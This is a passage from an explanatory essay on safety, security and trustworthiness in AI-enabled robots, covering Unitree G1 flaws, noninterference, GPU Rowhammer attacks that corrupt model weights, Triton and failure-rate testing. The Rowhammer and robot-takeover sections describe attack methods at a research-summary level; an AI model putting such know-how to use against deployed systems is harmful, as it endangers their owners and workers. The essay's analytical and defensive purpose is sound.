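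Even so, Mayoral-Vilches's longer report, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), rates the G1's overall security B+, and the shorter paper calls it the most mature that the three researchers had seen in a commercial robot. That ranking partly reflects the state of security in other robots. The grade also seems to reflect the effort that went into the design, such as encrypted settings that resisted more than 500 attempts to decode them fully, although an attacker needs only one way in. The shorter paper's comparison with the industry average lists the G1 as having no hard-coded secrets, but its shared keys are hard-coded secrets. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops the AI security tool that the shorter paper recommends as a defence.

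The question of the maker's access had already come up with Unitree's robot dogs. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reported that the company had shipped its Go1 with an apparent backdoor through which anyone could spy on customers around the world. In a talk listed by CCC, the German hackers' association, another team described taking over internet-connected G1s and unlocking movements that Unitree's firmware forbids on consumer models. Owners who unlock those movements on their own robots can be attackers from Unitree's point of view, though they may be breaking no one else's rules.

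### What one run can show

Computer scientists have a more exact way to compare safety and security requirements, which is to ask how much of a system's behaviour an observer must see to detect a violation. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, represent one run of a system as a trace, the sequence of states it passes through. The system is the set *T* of all its possible traces. A trace property *P* is a set of permitted traces, and the system has the property if all its traces are permitted:

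*T ⊨ P* if and only if *T ⊆ P*

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport coined the term "safety property" for a trace property that rules out some bad event, such as "the arm never moves while the scanner reports a person". A run that breaks a safety property does so at a definite moment, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. An observer of a single run can therefore detect the violation at the first bad state. The bad event need not involve injury, so "the robot never plays music" is also a safety property. Some other trace properties, called liveness properties, require something good to happen eventually, such as an answer to every request. An observer cannot establish that a request will go unanswered just by waiting, because the answer might still come.

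Many secrecy requirements do not fit this pattern. Noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982, requires that secret inputs make no difference to what outsiders observe. It applies to systems that always respond in the same way to the same inputs. For every run *t*, such a system must also have a run *t′* that has no secret inputs but looks the same to an outsider.

Suppose the warehouse manager can secretly mark a trailer as high-value, which makes the robot handle that trailer's boxes more gently. A thief outside the fence can see the boxes being unloaded but not the mark. Two trailers arrive, each with 100 plain boxes.

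- **Run A:** the manager leaves the trailer unmarked. A box comes out every 12 seconds, and the job takes 20 minutes.
- **Run B:** the manager marks the trailer. A box comes out every 18 seconds, and the job takes 30 minutes.

Each run looks harmless because the robot hits nobody, stays within its speed limits and never displays the mark. A thief who saw only run B would learn nothing, since the robot might always take 18 seconds per box, but one who has seen both runs and knows that the robot slows down for valuable goods can tell which trailer to rob. Noninterference fails because the robot has no run matching run B in which the manager leaves the trailer unmarked and the boxes still come out every 18 seconds.

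A rule that checks each run separately cannot catch this leak without also rejecting robots that do not leak. One robot might always take 12 seconds and another always 18, whatever the manager does. Neither reveals the mark, so a rule that accepts every robot that does not leak must permit all their runs. Run A is one of the 12-second robot's runs and run B is one of the 18-second robot's, so the rule permits both and therefore accepts the leaking robot too.

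Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on the whole set of runs a hyperproperty. A hyperproperty *H* is a set of permitted systems, each of which is a set of traces, and a system *T* satisfies it if *T ∈ H*. Hyperproperties can express every trace property, as well as requirements such as noninterference that trace properties cannot. To test the robot for this leak, an engineer has to simulate it twice with the same boxes and different marks, then look for any difference the thief could see.

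Specifications usually allow a range of behaviour, and the engineer picks from that range. This choice never breaks a trace property, since any selection of permitted runs contains only permitted runs, but it can break a hyperproperty. Suppose the specification allows either 12 or 18 seconds per box for any trailer. The permitted timings are the same whether or not a trailer is marked, so they do not reveal the mark. If the engineer chooses 18 seconds for marked trailers and 12 for the rest, the system still meets the specification, but its timing now reveals which trailers are marked.

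Safety requirements do not always concern single runs, and security requirements do not always concern comparisons between runs. For example, "The robot executes no unauthorised command" is a security requirement that an observer can check run by run. Clarkson and Schneider define access control as a trace property. At every step, the rights that an operation needs must be among those that an access table gives to whoever requested it, so an accurate log of one run is enough to find a violation.

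Safety engineers also set requirements that cannot be checked from a single run. SIL 2 limits how often a protective function may fail dangerously, and one failure does not show that the rate is too high. The limit resembles Clarkson and Schneider's example of a hyperproperty, a maximum average response time over all runs.

Checking commands against an access table also cannot reveal that the table is wrong. If Unitree's cloud service in effect allowed any account holder to fetch any robot's key, then Laflamme's requests complied with a faulty rule.

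### Memory errors caused on purpose

An attacker can do damage using only permitted commands. In a Rowhammer attack on a GPU, the attacker reads only memory that the system has allotted to them, but an electrical side effect of those reads can flip bits in someone else's data. A log of the commands would therefore contain nothing forbidden.

*GPUHammer* assumes that the attacker can run ordinary programs on a GPU that the victim also uses, and that the memory's optional error correction is switched off. The researchers tested three NVIDIA models, spending 30 hours on each of four sections of memory per GPU. They caused eight bit flips on the A6000, a workstation model, and none on the A100 or the RTX 3080.

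They then used individual flips from the A6000 against five well-known image-recognition models. Each of two flips, on its own, cut average accuracy from 71% to under 0.1%, while two others had almost no effect because they changed a different part of the stored number. The models' weights were 16-bit numbers, and a flip in the leading bit of the exponent multiplies a weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. The accuracy figures are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight, but with one of the damaging flips, eight attempts were enough on average to destroy more than 99% of the accuracy.

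A warehouse robot with its own accelerator faces little risk from this attacker, because strangers do not run programs on it. Someone who broke in through a Bluetooth flaw like the G1's would have easier ways to cause trouble. The risk is greater for a robot that sends its camera images to a rented GPU in a data centre.

*GPUHammer* recommended turning on error correction, which repairs a single flipped bit in a small block of memory. On the A6000, it takes up about 6.5% of the memory and slows machine-learning tasks by 3% to 10%. NVIDIA gives the same advice, but Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, found two cloud providers that left error correction off by default. They also showed that an attacker could do more than spoil a model's accuracy. They used permitted commands to flip bits in the tables that determine which memory each program can reach, which let them read other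 users' data, including secret cryptographic keys, and then take control of the whole computer.

By November 2026 error correction was no longer a sufficient defence either. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) caused 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA GPU models with error correction off, compared with 16 per gigabyte in *GPUHammer*. With that many flips, some fall in the same block. They found 387 double flips, which error correction can detect but not repair, and two triple flips, which it can miss.

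They then attacked an A6000 with error correction on and caused an unrepairable error about once an hour. Each of these errors puts the GPU out of action until someone resets it, so an attacker can use the mechanism that protects data integrity to make the GPU unavailable. The researchers also took control of the computer despite the error correction. They could not test the other three models with error correction on, because they had rented them from a cloud provider that offered no way to switch it on. An A6000 set up as NVIDIA advised in 2025 withstood every attack of this kind published by then, but a year later the same unchanged card was vulnerable.

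## Whether safety and security are one property or two

Some engineers consider safety and security one property because an attack and a malfunction can cause the same harm, and the same safeguard might prevent both. For example, a warehouse robot's arm could break a worker's wrist because an intruder took control of it or because its vision model made a mistake, and a laser scanner might prevent the injury in either case. Others consider them two properties because showing that a robot is protected against an intelligent attacker requires different evidence from showing that it is protected against accidents. Security can also fail without endangering anyone, as when a thief copies the robot's camera footage.

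Whether safety and security are one property or two affects who has to examine the robot. A single team could assess both with one method if they are the same property, but if they are separate, a certificate for one is no evidence of the other.

Ordinary language does not help much in deciding whether safety and security are one property or two. German has one word for both, *Sicherheit*, and so does Spanish, *seguridad*, as Kriaa (2016) points out in *Joint safety and security modeling for risk assessment in cyber physical systems*. Schön (2010) complains in *Sécurité des systèmes critiques et cybercriminalité* that the French *sécurité* translates both English words and confuses even well-informed people. Kriaa's French summary, however, separates the two meanings by using *sûreté* for safety.

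Chinese engineers use *anquan* for both safety and security. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, proposes keeping that word for safety and using *anbao*, which suggests guarding people and premises, for security. Zhao's reason is that using one word for both can lead reviewers to overlook a problem. For example, a carmaker might claim that its automated car can cope with every dangerous situation on a list, even though an attacker could install an update that changes how the car perceives its surroundings. Reviewers who hear only of an "anquan problem" may ask whether the list is long enough without asking how the car checks its updates.

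When a language has only one word for safety and security, its speakers can miss a distinction between them, but having two words does not prove that there is one. Kriaa notes that even in languages with both words, electrical engineers and nuclear engineers mean different things by them.

### Accident or malice

The most familiar distinction between safety and security is intent. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) describes AI safety as protection from unintentional harm and AI security as protection from intentional harm.

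Karanikas (2018), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Safety and Security*, argues that the test for distinguishing safety from security should be whether someone intended the outcome, since many accidents begin with a deliberate action that turns out to be wrong. A worker who tapes over the robot's scanner, for example, acts deliberately, but wants the boxes unloaded faster and does not want anyone hurt.

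That resolves the tape example but causes a problem when an attack hits an unintended target. Criminals sometimes aim ransomware, which encrypts files and demands payment, at office computers and hit industrial control systems by mistake, a danger StJohn-Green describes in *If It Is Not Secure, It Is Not Safe*. If such an infection disabled a robot's safety controller and a worker was hurt, nobody would have intended the injury. Karanikas's test would therefore make it a safety event, although an attack caused it and better defences against attackers would have prevented it.

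Even a clearly malicious act may be a matter of safety as well as security. In 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 deliberately crashed the aircraft, killing everyone on board. Karanikas finds it strange that investigators treated this as a safety event. But the label may only reflect which agency investigates air crashes, and it is hard to call a flight safe when everyone on it died, whatever the co-pilot intended.

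### Which way the harm travels

Another proposal distinguishes safety from security by the direction of harm rather than by motive. Safety protects the world from the system, while security protects the system from the world. Zhao takes this distinction from the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, and accepts that it is not a complete definition.

The 2011 disaster at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant is an awkward case for distinguishing safety from security by the direction of harm. A tsunami flooded the plant, so the harm first travelled from the world to the system, but the flood was not a security breach. Karanikas uses both this example and the 1984 murder of Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, by two of her bodyguards, who belonged to the system that was supposed to protect her. An employee who sabotages the warehouse robot presents the same difficulty. The employee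 is outside the system if "the system" means the machine, but inside it if the term means the warehouse and its staff.

*The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) combines the two distinctions, system versus environment and malicious versus accidental, and takes its name from their initials. The table applies both to the warehouse robot and includes harm that starts and ends inside the machine.

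| | Accidental | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| The robot harms its surroundings | The vision model misses a kneeling worker | An intruder steers the arm into a worker |
| The surroundings harm the robot | Rain from a leaking roof ruins the accelerator | A vandal sends commands that burn out the motors |
| The harm stays inside the robot | A worn transistor corrupts the stored map | A hidden circuit in the accelerator erases the map |

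Both lines place the kneeling worker under safety and the vandal under security. They classify the intruder differently, because the act is malicious but makes the robot harm the world. They also classify the leaking roof differently, because it involves no malice but would be a security problem if only direction mattered. Direction can't be used to classify harm that stays inside the robot.

Karanikas reads SEMA as a rule under which security risks are malicious and come from outside, while safety risks are accidental and come from the system. On that reading, four of the six cases above would be neither safety nor security risks. However, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet offer SEMA mainly as a way to compare definitions. They applied it to definitions from power grids, nuclear power and telecommunications and found inconsistencies and overlaps. SEMA is more convincing for this purpose, because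 engineers who disagree about "security" can at least use it to show which cases they mean.

### Direct harm and harm through others

In 1992 the British computer scientists Alan Burns, John McDermid and John Dobson proposed looking at how harm is caused and at its degree. They called a system safety-critical if its failure could harm people directly, and security-critical if its failure could help someone else harm them. On degree, they distinguished absolute harm, such as a death, from relative harm, a loss of advantage over someone else, as when a competitor learns a firm's prices.

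The causal test handles accidents to security equipment well. If the lock on the warehouse door jams open by itself, the failure concerns security because it lets a thief in, even though nobody caused it maliciously. The test also allows one attack to involve both properties. If an intruder gets past the robot's password check and swings the arm, breaking someone's wrist, the password check has had a security failure and the arm controller a safety failure.

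But whether harm is direct depends on how much of the machine the analyst considers. A failed laser scanner doesn't hurt anyone by itself, and like the jammed lock, it only removes a barrier. The failure counts as direct once the analyst considers the scanner and the arm together, and people who buy scanners separately from arms would need to agree on that before using the test.

The severity of harm also does not depend on whether a system causes it directly or through somebody else. A leaked shift roster could help a violent former partner find and kill a worker. The leak causes harm only through another person, which suggests a security problem, but the harm is as severe as any that a robot arm could cause.

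### Leveson's case for one property

Nancy Leveson, who objected to treating safety as a kind of reliability, argues that safety and security are two aspects of the same property. She defines safety as freedom from losses and lets a system's stakeholders decide what counts as a loss. Losses may include deaths, damaged equipment, pollution, a failed mission or a ruined reputation. The definition covers losses from any cause, so a loss caused by an attacker is a failure of safety.

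Leveson's next premise is that intent does not change the loss. An explosion at a chemical plant does the same damage whether someone planned it or opened the wrong valve by mistake. The last premise is that one analysis can find both deliberate and accidental causes. If all these premises are right, separate disciplines for safety and security mostly duplicate each other's work.

Leveson illustrates the last premise with an aircraft's brakes. The hazard is that the aircraft slows too little after landing, which can happen if the pilots have armed the automatic brakes but the control unit never applies them. Without yet considering an attacker, the analyst looks for causes and finds, among others, that the computer may fail to recognise a landing on a wet runway.

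To cover security, the analyst adds attacks to the list of causes for the same hazard. The analyst asks how an adversary could cause the same error in the computer's model of the vehicle or stop its command from working. An attacker could fake the wheel-speed signal, delay it by flooding the network, or cut power to the sensors. An attacker could also inject a command that switches the brakes to a mode in which they ignore the control unit.

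Leveson treats Stuxnet in the same way. This computer worm, discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. The loss was damaged centrifuges, and the hazard was that they would spin too fast. A controller could cause this by ordering more speed when they were already at their maximum, perhaps because of a false speed reading. The false reading could come from a broken sensor or an attacker, and a mechanical limiter would protect the centrifuges in either case.

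The limiter example is a good argument for designing out hazards before considering who might cause them, but a weaker one for ignoring intent. An attacker stopped by a limiter might look for another way to damage the centrifuge, which a broken sensor would not do. Intent therefore affects what is likely to happen next, though not the damage already done.

An attacker can also change the system that the analyst has studied. In StJohn-Green's example, someone plugs in a cheap USB device that adds an external wireless connection not shown on any of the designers' diagrams. StJohn-Green argues that engineers can never show that their list of possible attacks is complete. Leveson's kind of top-down analysis therefore needs a second process to deal with newly discovered vulnerabilities throughout the system's life.

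The first premise, that every kind of loss is a failure of safety, makes security part of safety by definition. Leveson acknowledges this and regards definitions as choices that are useful or not, rather than right or wrong.

Leveson also claims that researchers and companies have compared these methods with conventional ones about a hundred times, and that the newer methods proved superior every time. That is a remarkable record, but it comes from the methods' leading advocate, who does not break it down. The total covers both the general approach to safety and the version that includes security, so readers can't tell how many of the comparisons involved attackers. Companies may also be less likely to report disappointing trials. The record is a good reason to try the methods, but it has little bearing on whether safety and security are one property or two, since a single tool can be good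 at finding two kinds of problem.

### Why an attack has no failure rate

The British computer scientist Peter Ladkin objects to applying the safety engineer's idea of risk to security. He argues in *The Notion of Security Risk* that one part of that idea, probability, has no proper equivalent when harm depends on an attacker.

Suppose a program can enter a state that leads to harm. As long as nobody knows how to cause that state on purpose, it arises only by chance, and engineers can estimate how often. Once somebody has devised an exploit, a way to cause the state deliberately, the chance of harm depends on who has the exploit, whether they can reach the machine and what mood they are in. Ladkin asks how likely it is that such a person has just quarrelled with a lover and wants to wreck something, a probability that engineers cannot find by measuring the machine.

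Ladkin therefore grades vulnerabilities by the obstacles that still stand between an attacker and a hazard. The examples from the warehouse are invented.

| Level | Situation | On the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody knows about the vulnerability | The safety controller accepts software from anyone, but no one has noticed |
| 2 | Someone knows about it, but no exploit is known | A technician notices but has no harmful program to load |
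| 3 | An exploit exists | Someone writes a program that makes the controller ignore the scanner |
| 4 | There is also a way to get the exploit into the system | The laptop used for maintenance is connected to the internet |
| 5 | The exploit is in place | The program is on the controller and only has to run |

Some attacks misuse a service that the machine already offers, for example by flooding it with requests. These attacks need no installation, so level 3 is the highest they can reach. Ladkin would report the level and type of attack with the severity of the hazard, and leave out probability. A vulnerability can rise from level 2 to level 3 overnight, without any change to the robot, if someone writes a program that exploits it and puts it up for sale.

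Ladkin illustrates the consequences with a protective device in a large building that cuts the electricity when current leaks, for example when someone touches a live wire. Experience suggests that the device will malfunction once a year, and the safety analysis accepts that risk. An intruder then gets in through a smart electricity meter and reprograms the device to stop working. Staff notice and reset it, but the intruder does the same thing the next day. The hazard now occurs daily, 365 times as often as the analysis assumed.

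The change would be far greater for the warehouse robot. By the earlier calculation, its stopping function fails dangerously about once in 1,600 years of normal use. An intruder who disabled it once a day would multiply that rate by more than half a million.

Researchers disagree about whether attacks can be given probabilities. Kriaa's method estimates probabilities for sequences of events that may include attacks as well as failures, and Kriaa tried it on a model of a hydroelectric plant. Kriaa acknowledges that attacks are harder to predict than breakdowns, because they depend on the attacker's skill and motivation, and that security specialists do not always accept such figures. These estimates may help an engineer decide which of two designs is easier to attack, but it would be unwise to add them to a measured failure rate and present the total as though both parts were equally reliable.

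Ladkin's objection is therefore serious for anyone who wants to include attacks in a figure such as a safety integrity level. It matters less for Leveson's method, which is used to identify conditions that must never occur and does not require their probabilities. Safety engineers also lack probabilities for some of their own problems, such as programming mistakes and the vision model's blind spots, but workers do not deliberately search for those blind spots as an attacker might.

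### The attack on a safety system

In 2017 attackers used malware that researchers later called Triton to break into the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Such a system is separate from the computers that run the plant day to day, and it shuts the process down when it detects dangerous conditions such as excessive pressure.

The target was a Schneider Electric Triconex system, which has three redundant channels and checks them for discrepancies. StJohn-Green reports that the attackers seem to have made a mistake that triggered this check and revealed them. StJohn-Green calls this the first reported cyberattack on such a system, and thinks anyone who put in so much time and skill probably had a larger aim, such as causing a major accident.

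Disabling a safety system does not cause an explosion by itself. StJohn-Green imagines a disgruntled employee who wants a storage tank to overflow. The employee must defeat both the control system, which would normally stop filling the tank, and the safety system, which should step in if the control system does not. Engineers consider it very unlikely that both will fail at once, provided that they fail independently, but an attacker can make them fail at the same time.

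StJohn-Green takes the title *If It Is Not Secure, It Is Not Safe* from a slogan that Bloomfield's team published in 2013. Triton supports the slogan for machines whose protective functions an attacker can reach, but it is too strong as a general rule. The warehouse robot's camera footage might be open to anyone on the internet while a separately wired scanner with no network connection still stopped the arm every time. Zhao reads the slogan more narrowly, to mean that a security problem can defeat an argument for safety. On that reading, safety may depend on security, as it may depend on good brakes, but the two are still different properties.

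Security can depend on safety too. Karanikas points out that an accidental fire may destroy surveillance cameras and leave a site open to intruders.

Some measures improve both safety and security. Kriaa gives the example of a message authentication code, a short tag, computed with a secret key, that shows whether a message changed in transit. It detects electrical interference as well as tampering, so it can replace the simpler checks that safety engineers use. Other measures help only one property, and some help one at the expense of the other. Kriaa notes that duplicating a component may not improve security, because the copy has the same vulnerability. Triton is a partial exception because redundancy exposed the attackers, though it might not have if they had been more careful.

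### What each side can concede

People who regard safety and security as separate can accept that an attack which injures someone is a failure of both, and that a safety argument is incomplete if it assumes everyone near the machine is honest. Neither point requires merging the two fields. Zhao describes a framework by Johnson and Kelly in which safety and security teams work largely apart but exchange information in an organised way.

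Stolen information is a harder case for those who treat safety and security as one property. Suppose a competitor copies the robot's footage and learns the warehouse's layout, but nobody is hurt and nothing breaks. Leveson's definition could count this as a loss, but then every stolen price list would be a safety failure. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) accepts something close to this for AI agents. It defines safety as preventing unacceptable outcomes to people, organisations or society, whether accidental or adversarial, and treats security as a narrower term within it.

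*The Opportunity to Regulate Cybersecurity in the EU (and the World)* (2022) keeps the ordinary meanings of safety and security. Under these meanings, data theft does not directly involve safety, and an injury caused by a physical failure unrelated to a machine's software does not involve security. This usage seems better for AI-enabled hardware, because a buyer who asks whether a robot is safe wants to know whether it could injure someone, and an answer that mixes injuries with leaked floor plans is less useful.

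Confidentiality also fits badly into Leveson's analysis, the method that is supposed to unite the two fields. The analysis is used to find hazardous states of the system, but a leak that violates noninterference may show up only when someone compares two runs that each look harmless. Specialists seem to have noticed the mismatch. *Recommendations for Security and Safety Co-engineering*, a review of some 160 publications on joint work by the European project MERgE, found that safety engineers were driving that work. Security experts borrowed safety methods when their main concern was integrity or availability, but not when it was confidentiality.

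The dividing lines failed partly because they required every event to fall on one side or the other. Safety is about an outcome, harm, whereas security is about a kind of cause, a deliberate and unauthorised act. Both fail when the intruder breaks a worker's wrist. Only safety fails when the vision model misses a kneeling worker, and only security fails when the competitor copies the footage. Safety and security are therefore two properties with some overlap, which is large in any machine that can both move and receive messages.

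For the warehouse robot, the safety and security teams can share one list of hazards, as Leveson recommends. The security team also needs a list of what is worth stealing, and it has to reopen its assessment whenever someone finds a new way in.

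## Trustworthiness as correct operation that can be demonstrated

A robot can be safe and secure without its buyer being able to tell. Nobody can watch the warehouse robot for 1,600 years to check how often its stopping function fails, and few people could find a malicious circuit in its accelerator. The buyer has to rely on evidence, so a trustworthy robot must both operate correctly and have evidence to show that it does.

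ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022) defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". According to its notes, verifiability includes measuring something and demonstrating it with objective evidence, and trustworthiness can apply to organisations, services and data as well as products.

The weak point of this definition is the word "expectations", because people's expectations can differ or be too low. A warehouse operator expects the robot to unload boxes quickly, while the worker beside it expects not to be injured, and the robot might verifiably meet only one of these expectations. If everyone expects a cheap robot to break within a month and it verifiably does, the definition, read literally, makes it trustworthy. The definition works better once someone has written the expectations down as requirements that others can criticise.

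### An umbrella term or a separate property

Some engineers use "trustworthiness" as an umbrella term for every good quality a system might have. The ISO/IEC notes list safety, security and accountability among the characteristics of trustworthiness, which encourages this use. Other engineers use the word more narrowly, to mean that a system works correctly and that someone can show it does.

Speith, Speith and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability as a Requirement for Hardware*, use the narrower meaning. They adopt a definition by Kästner and colleagues, under which a system *S* is trustworthy to a person *H* in a context *C* if and only if:

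- *S* works properly in *C*, and
- if *H* came to believe this, *H* would be justified in believing it.

*H* does not actually have to believe it, so a robot can be trustworthy even if nobody trusts it.

Whether a designer can give up safety to gain trustworthiness depends on the definition of trustworthiness. If a trustworthy robot is by definition safe, secure, accountable and reliable, then removing its laser scanner makes it less safe and therefore less trustworthy, whatever else improves. Under a weighted score, better security could make up for worse safety, but the designer would be trading safety for security, and the single score would hide that trade.

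Under the narrower meaning, designers can face a choice between safety and trustworthiness. Suppose a new camera system detects more people than the laser scanner does, but its maker has no good way to prove it. A designer who keeps the scanner accepts a little more danger in return for a robot whose safety can be demonstrated.

People who use the umbrella meaning also have to decide what belongs under it. Nasr-Azadani and Chatelain (2024), in *The Journey to Trustworthy AI*, argue that "trustworthy AI" has no concrete definition because each discipline fills it with the attributes it wants. Rama and colleagues, who keep only four attributes for chips, define them like this:

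- **Correct functionality:** the chip does what its designers intended, and nothing else.
- **Reliability:** it continues to do so throughout its lifetime without failing.
- **Security:** it resists unauthorised access, manipulation and malicious interference.
- **Functional safety:** its protective functions keep the risk of injury acceptable.

Rama and colleagues chose these four attributes because the engineers responsible for each usually work independently and have their own idea of a trustworthy chip. A chip with a design mistake may give the same wrong answer for ten years, which makes it reliable but not correct. The words "and nothing else" rule out a chip with a hidden malicious circuit, even if it passes every ordinary test. Rama and colleagues also require the chip's functionality to be verifiable, though they do not list verifiability as a fifth attribute.

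The narrower meaning of trustworthiness is more useful for AI-enabled hardware because buyers already have words for safety and security but need one for whether anyone can demonstrate that claims about the hardware are true.

### Trust, reliance and trusted components

Trust is a person's attitude towards a machine, whereas trustworthiness is a quality of the machine and the evidence about it. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Ethics*, treat trust as a person's own estimate of the probability that a system will behave as they prefer. The estimate can be too high or too low. A worker who thinks a robot detects people 99.99% of the time, when the true figure is 97%, will walk too close to it. Another worker may refuse to go near a robot with very good safeguards.

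According to Zhu and colleagues, the features of a particular AI system play only a minor role in how much people trust it. Regulation, familiarity and worries about jobs also matter. A survey showing that the public trusts warehouse robots is therefore poor evidence that the robots are trustworthy.

"Trusted" has a special meaning in security engineering that can mislead buyers. The British security engineer Ross Anderson, following usage at the US National Security Agency, called a component trusted if its failure could break the system's security, and trustworthy if it would not fail. The warehouse robot's safety controller is trusted in this sense because the workers' safety depends on it, even if its software is very poor. Good designers try to have as few trusted components as possible. Similarly, "trusted manufacturing" in Speith and colleagues' list of methods means making chips in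 domestic factories so that foreign ones cannot tamper with them, but domestic factories can still make mistakes.

Some philosophers think that nobody can trust a machine. Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trusting someone means relying on their goodwill, which is why a person can betray us. Her example was Immanuel Kant, whose walks were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If Kant had overslept, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they had only relied on his habits. In 2020 Mark Ryan applied this kind of argument to AI, concluding that people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it, because it has no feelings towards its users and cannot be held responsible for what it does. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, makes the related argument that trustworthy agency requires intentional action and an understanding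 of the norms that apply to it.

C. Thi Nguyen, another philosopher, replies that trust need not involve goodwill. A climber trusts a rope by no longer asking whether it will hold, and may feel something close to betrayal if it snaps. On this account, people trust whatever they have stopped questioning, including phones and the ground. The definition Zhu and colleagues use also fits a rope or a robot, since people can estimate how likely it is to behave as they prefer.

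Nguyen's account describes how people treat machines more accurately than Baier's does, but the engineering property does not depend on which of them is right. Brian Randell's definition, which Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree (2022) quote in *Legal Provocations for HCI*, requires only that people can "justifiably" rely on the service that a computer delivers. Anyone who objects to the word "trustworthy" could say "fit to rely on" instead and would need the same evidence. Ryan's argument is stronger against a maker that talks about trust to make the robot sound responsible for its own accidents.

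### A dangerous specification and a safe robot without evidence

Correct operation might mean following the specification or meeting the need behind it, and a robot can do one without the other. Suppose the specification requires a robot's arm to stop within half a second when someone comes within one metre. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second, a speed that safety engineers commonly assume, covers 0.8 metres in that time. If the arm is moving towards them at 2 metres per second, it can cover up to another metre before it stops. Together they can close a gap of up to 1.8 metres, so the arm could follow the specification and still hit the person.

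The maker then tests the arm 10,000 times, and it always stops within half a second. This is excellent evidence that the arm meets its specification, but the robot will still hit people. If "properly" means "as specified", the robot is trustworthy even though it is dangerous. Under the ISO/IEC definition, it is untrustworthy to the worker, who expects not to be hit, though it may satisfy an operator who has read only the specification.

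The best solution is to name the requirement. The robot can be trusted to stop within half a second, but not to leave people unhurt. Verification, which checks the robot against its specification, would reveal no fault, but validation, which checks that the robot meets the need it was built for, should reveal the mistake as soon as someone compares the stopping distance with a person's walking speed.

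Suppose a small workshop builds a safe robot, but a fire destroys the design records and test results. The robot is not trustworthy to a buyer, who cannot distinguish it from a dangerous robot that has not yet caused an accident. If an independent laboratory later tests the robot thoroughly and publishes the results, it becomes trustworthy even though the robot itself has not changed.

Kästner and colleagues define trustworthiness relative to a particular person, so a robot can be trustworthy to its maker, who has the test results, but not to a buyer who has never seen them. The robot must also work properly, which is the definition's first condition. A robot that does not is untrustworthy even to a buyer who reasonably believes a skilfully forged certificate.

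Buyers may also be unable to use the evidence they get. Speith and colleagues surveyed 18 hardware experts about five ways of making chips easier to understand: domestic manufacturing, certification, open designs, testing and physical examination. The experts thought none of them would work well for end users. The sample was small and recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, but the result is plausible. Most buyers will have to rely on a specialist's judgement, so they will also need some reason to trust the specialist.

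### How many hours without a failure

Testing seems the most direct evidence of a low failure rate, but the required number of hours grows quickly as the rate falls. Suppose dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate of *p* per hour. The probability of seeing none in *t* hours is *e*^(−*pt*). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, engineers need a test so long that a machine with rate *p* would get through it without a failure only 5% of the time:

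*e*^(−*pt*) = 0.05, so *t* = ln 20 / *p* ≈ 3 / *p*

A machine-year in the table is one machine running day and night for a year.

| Rate to demonstrate, per hour | Hours needed without a failure | Machine-years |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 0.34 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 |

A rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour is the stricter end of SIL 2, the integrity level that the warehouse robot's stopping function was supposed to reach. To demonstrate this rate, a maker with 1,000 test robots would have to run them continuously for almost three and a half years without a dangerous failure. If one occurred, the total running time required would rise to about 47 million hours, or 5,400 machine-years. Sifakis gives 10⁻⁸ per hour as typical of the demands on safety-critical systems, and concludes that AI components alone cannot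 currently guarantee it.

The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was lower than the US rate. That rate was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

The 95% is not the probability that the machine is good enough, which would also depend on what engineers knew about it before the test. The calculation assumes that the test conditions match those of normal use, that someone notices every dangerous failure, and that the machine stays the same throughout. A software update breaks the last assumption, so in principle the count starts again from zero.

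Robot software now changes far faster than anyone could collect 30 million hours of operation. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), an analysis of robot-control benchmarks, found that nine of the ten highest-ranked control programs were less than three months old. A fleet would need about 14,000 robots running continuously to collect that many hours in three months.

Engineers avoid some of this work by testing parts separately and combining their failure rates, as in the calculation for the stopping function. That is reasonable for contactors, which factories have used for decades, but a new vision model has no such history.

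### What a success rate leaves unsaid

Makers of AI-controlled robots publish success rates more often than failure rates per hour. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind model for controlling robots and credited it with better dexterity, reliability and safety. In a trial with Mercedes-Benz, a humanoid robot using the model had a success rate of 96%.

The trial took place on working production lines in Hungary and Germany, according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Apptronik's Apollo 2 robot picked metal brackets out of a bin and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long they took or how fast the line was running.

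More attempts give a more precise estimate of the robot's true success rate. If the robot succeeded 24 times out of 25, or 96% of the time, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 99.9%. With 960 successes out of 1,000, the observed rate is the same, but the interval is about 95% to 97%.

Even a precise 96% success rate would not show whether the robot was safe, because dropping a bracket and hitting a worker both count as failures. Suppose the robot attempts to pick a bracket every 30 seconds, so that it makes 120 attempts an hour and fails about five times. SIL 2 requires fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, so no more than about one in five million of the robot's failures could be dangerous, unless a separate system protected people. The robot might also injure someone during an attempt that counted as a success.

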